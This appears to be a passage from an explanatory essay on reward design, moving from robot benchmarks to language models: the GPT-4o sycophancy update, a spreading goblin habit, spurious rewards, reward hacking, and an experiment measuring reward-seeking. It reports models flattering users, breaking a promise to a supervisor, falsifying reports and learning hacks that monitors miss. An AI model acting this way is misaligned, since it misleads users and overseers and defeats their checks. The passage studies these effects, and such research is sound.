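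The opposing view is that benchmarks only move the intuition elsewhere, because someone had to choose the 21 tasks and decide what counts as doing well on them. For Assistax, the BIRD researchers wrote the scores themselves. For humanoid walking, their score is the average forward speed as a fraction of 1 meter per second, capped at 1, so a robot could get full marks by hopping sideways in the right direction at that speed. They had to choose this measure much as a designer chooses a reward.

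The choice of tasks can determine which algorithm performs best. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran the same algorithms on two popular versions of the one-legged hopper. Two algorithms that plan with a learned model did at least as well as a standard one on the first version but earned no reward on the second. The researchers criticize the practice of choosing benchmarks by intuitive labels such as "legged robots", since results don't carry over even between two hoppers.

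A benchmark's hidden rewards can decide it too. At some point, someone replaced Meta-World's hand-written rewards without documenting the change, and later papers compared results from before and after it. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran three algorithms that learn ten tasks at once. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Algorithm | As published side by side | All on the old rewards | All on the new rewards |
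|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization came last in the published comparison but first under both sets of rewards, though only narrowly under the new set. This example supports both views, because a benchmark misled researchers about which algorithm was best and a more careful benchmark experiment exposed the error.

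Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that benchmarks show that a method worked but not why. They also calculate that reliable rankings require a lot of computation. In their tests of eight standard algorithms, with the simplest way of averaging results, confidence intervals became trustworthy only at roughly 50 to 100 runs per algorithm and task. BIRD used five or ten. Its top two rankings are based on many tasks and are probably still reliable, but the order of the published methods may not be. Jordan and colleagues recommend controlled experiments to find out how a method works, and BIRD's test of 30 choices is a step in that direction. For example, it shows that a four-turn history helps, but not what the model does with it.

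No experiment on BIRD can establish that its scores measure the right thing, as the critics say. But an intuition is easier to challenge when it is written down as a score than when it stays in a designer's head. Two people needed only 257 clips to show that the humanoid reward was a poor measure of walking, and anyone can now propose a better one and rerun the methods. This makes reward design more scientific only if researchers change the measures that fail, and HumanoidBench's rewards were still in use two years after Meser and colleagues described the problem.

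No one yet knows how the ranking would change under a better measure. Eight methods and 21 tasks make 168 combinations, so the human study had fewer than two clips for each. ERA-S is the best of these methods at raising benchmark scores on simulated robots, but a designer who cares about how a robot walks can't tell from the ranking which method to use.

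## Predicting what a reward will teach a language model

In the BIRD study, people watched the trained humanoid robots to find out what the rewards had taught them. This is harder with a chatbot, because it answers questions on every subject and people can read only a tiny sample of its answers. A mature science of reward design would predict a reward's effects before training, but so far researchers have mostly explained the effects on language models afterwards.

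### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data.

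Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen simply because small effects add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.08 in favor of flattery. Any two changes leave the frank answer ahead by 0.04, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

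OpenAI also evaluated the combined model. The offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone. It released the update, then started restoring the earlier version four days after the rollout began.

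The measurements had supported the update despite intuitive doubts about it, and the doubts proved correct. OpenAI's A/B test was not fully independent of the reward. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that learns to get a thumbs-up by agreeing with people will also do well in a test that counts those ratings.

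The testers' success is also easy to overrate. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell whether such doubts predict trouble.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and adding tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it takes longer to measure, so a designer would discover mistakes later.

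### A reward that spread goblins

A less harmful case shows more clearly how a reward can teach something nobody considered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become much stronger. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

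OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the data sets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Nobody had intended this. A designer could have run the same comparison before training, but would have had to know to look for those words.

The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. OpenAI also describes how the habit can reinforce itself. Some of the model's own answers become examples for later training, so a word that one reward made common can become more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

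Predicting what a reward will teach a language model is harder than checking whether the reward favors the right answers, because the designer also has to predict which features of those answers the model will learn and where else it will use them.

### Improvement from random rewards

A model can improve even when the reward contains no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO, an algorithm that makes above-average answers more likely. The model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems started at 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by about 24.

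The same rewards did not work on every model. OLMo2-7B gained only from rewards for correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only from rewards that carried some information about correctness. A team that tested its reward only on the Qwen model might therefore conclude that the reward was good when almost any reward would have worked.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* explains the effect of random rewards by clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so the limit can only restrict how far it falls. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but for tokens the model already favors, the limit restrains only the downward pushes, so training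 strengthens the model's existing habits.

One of those habits, writing computer code to reason through a problem, was useful. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of the Qwen model's answers that did this rose from about 65 percent to more than 90 percent under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose too. A model whose strongest habits are unhelpful would not benefit in this way.

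Others doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had already seen test problems in its earlier training. On this view, random rewards help the model recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats problems as leaked if the model answered them incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. A problem that the model had learned to solve would also meet this condition, so the test can't show whether the gains come from recall or better reasoning.

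*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasizes the algorithm more. It argues that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and teaches it nothing about which are correct. The problems it used for training do not appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math's data, which is some evidence against contamination, though the list may be incomplete.

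A third criticism is that the first measurement may understate the original model's ability. Training may then appear to add skill when it only teaches the model to present its answers in the expected way. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

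These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the gain. A designer who knew about the clipping and the code habit could perhaps have predicted the Qwen result, but researchers identified these causes only after seeing it.

### When reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to hack rewards in training also began to misbehave in other ways. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists the misbehavior that this and related research points to: deception, sabotage of research, unauthorized help with harmful activities, and cyberattacks without human direction. These have little to do with cheating on a coding test, so a designer who examined only the test would be unlikely to foresee them.

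*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the spread. A model that earns reward by cheating may learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task, and then pursue it at the expense of other aims.

Inoculation prompting reduces the spread of this misbehavior by telling the model, in its training instructions, that exploiting the test is acceptable. The model can still cheat and get the reward, but cheating no longer conflicts with what it was asked to do. Højmark and colleagues warn that the method can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

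The framing result shows that two training runs can reward the same action and teach different lessons, so a complete forecast would have to account for the instructions as well as the reward.

Penalizing detected hacks can also unintentionally teach a model to hack in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose a hack earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a monitor deducts 2 from every hack it detects. A hack that the monitor detects nine times in ten earns −0.8 on average, while one that it detects one time in ten earns 0.8. Training therefore shifts the model from hacks the monitor usually detects to hacks it usually misses. After a while the monitor reports fewer hacks, even if the model hacks as often as before.

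Hu and colleagues propose a way around this called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack, GRAFT confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the team deletes after training. In their experiments, this removed both hacks the monitor could detect and hacks it couldn't, while the model still learned the task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. GRAFT's main attraction may be that the designer doesn't have to predict every hack, though the monitor has to detect some.

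### Whether training makes models seek reward

According to the Alignment Forum post mentioned earlier, trained agents do not generally pursue reward. A model can learn to write good code without any notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI test this claim. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, chosen for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

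Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because both motives lead to the same answer. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the two conflict. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, stating for example that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in Python code while users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

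grader gap = D₁ − D₂

where D₁ is the share of answers with double quotes from the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards them, and D₂ is the share from the other copy. If the shares are 80 and 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor.

The grader's and user's preferences must conflict to show whom the model is trying to please. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's taste, models inferred that the others shared it, so a change in style could have been meant for any of them. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want.

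They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew over the o3 run, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents.

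The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on two other sets, one of which used realistic programming exercises.

In a second experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found it needed the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

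| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference in each case. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader, even when the documents said that the company's leaders demanded honesty. A test on falsifying regulatory reports produced similar results.

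The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87 percent does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. They do show that a belief about the grader could make it honest, but this kind of honesty may disappear when the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party. The largest gaps mostly favored the party that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a small gap is poor evidence of whom a model was trained to please.

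The confirmation was stronger in models trained to hack rewards. For one style feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

The results from o3 may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a small course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it is a reason not to assume that more reinforcement learning always produces more reward-seeking.

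Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different tasks. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind raises the reward there by 0.5, while paying attention to the grader raises it by 0.01 on every kind. If what the model learns on one kind of task carries over fully to the others, the small gains add up to 1, twice the gain from the trick. If little carries over, the trick has the larger advantage. Whether reward-seeking emerges would then depend on the variety of tasks and on how far habits transfer, neither of which appears in any single reward function.

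### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Arguments like this one are easy to make but hard to compare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace them with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a mathematical account of why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be harmless, like mentioning goblins, or dangerous, like deceiving a supervisor. TSD separates the training pressures that change how often the trait appears, so a team can act on the one responsible. The researchers report confirming TSD across different training pipelines and models.

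A simpler formula from evolutionary biology, which is not TSD's own equation, shows how selection can be put into numbers. Let p be the share of answers with a trait, R₁ their average reward and R₀ the average reward of the rest. The average over all answers is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, so answers with the trait beat the average by (1 − p)(R₁ − R₀). If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its share and its advantage over the average, then

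change in p = η × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where η is the size of the training step. The factor p(1 − p) means that a trait changes slowly when it is very rare or nearly universal. The last factor determines the direction.

Suppose 1 percent of answers mention a goblin and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the others average 0.5. With η = 1, the share of answers that mention a goblin rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1 percentage points, in one step. If the difference in reward stays the same, more than half of all answers will mention a goblin after fewer than 50 steps.

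A team can estimate p, R₁ and R₀ before training by sampling answers and scoring them. Rare traits need large samples. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,000 answers include about ten with goblins, and the average reward of those ten is uncertain by about 0.06. That is too much to establish a difference of 0.1 with confidence. With 10,000 answers, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. Comparing answers to the same task, as OpenAI did, can reduce the noise further.

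Even an exact measurement of this kind doesn't explain why answers with goblins earn more reward. If playful answers earn more and goblins happen to appear only in those, goblins will become more common even though mentioning them doesn't itself raise the reward. Deleting the word from the training data might then leave the model just as playful, but writing about trolls instead.

The formula also can't be used to predict a hack that the model has yet to discover, because the predicted change is 0 when p is 0. It covers only the setting in which the reward applies, whereas the goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. R₁ can also change during training, for instance as a model gets better at cheating.

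The same distinction between explaining and predicting applies to any decomposition, including TSD. A decomposition that uses measurements taken during a training run can identify which pressure made a trait spread. To forecast the spread, a team would have to know those measurements in advance or show that they stay stable enough to extrapolate. It would also have to choose which trait to measure, and nobody at OpenAI would have chosen goblins before GPT-5.1.

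### Small runs as forecasts

Engineers usually run a small experiment first. They can train a model briefly, plot its reward against the amount of computation, and extend the curve. This may predict how much more reward a longer run will earn. The curve can't by itself predict the effect of a different reward function, because only the amount of computation varies along it. It also doesn't show whether the model earns more by solving problems or by cheating.

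A small run could measure traits as well as reward. In the cases above, this would have given some warning, but not always enough. The early o3 checkpoint broke its promise 16 points more often when it was taught that the grader rewards finishing. A team that saw only that figure would have had little reason to expect a difference of 78 points later. OpenAI tested the parts of the GPT-4o update separately, and the problem seems to have come from combining them. A small run on a Qwen model would have misled a team about how OLMo would behave.

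A more direct test would be to change the reward in small runs and check whether the differences persist in large ones. It would need many pairs of runs, with the traits to compare chosen beforehand, and teams can't afford to repeat the large runs.

It takes fewer resources to keep measuring during the large run itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking instead of waiting until after deployment. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough. They cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about one.

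An audit also has to come early enough to be useful. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward. When employees tested the model in the company's coding tool, goblins appeared in its output again, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt to suppress them.
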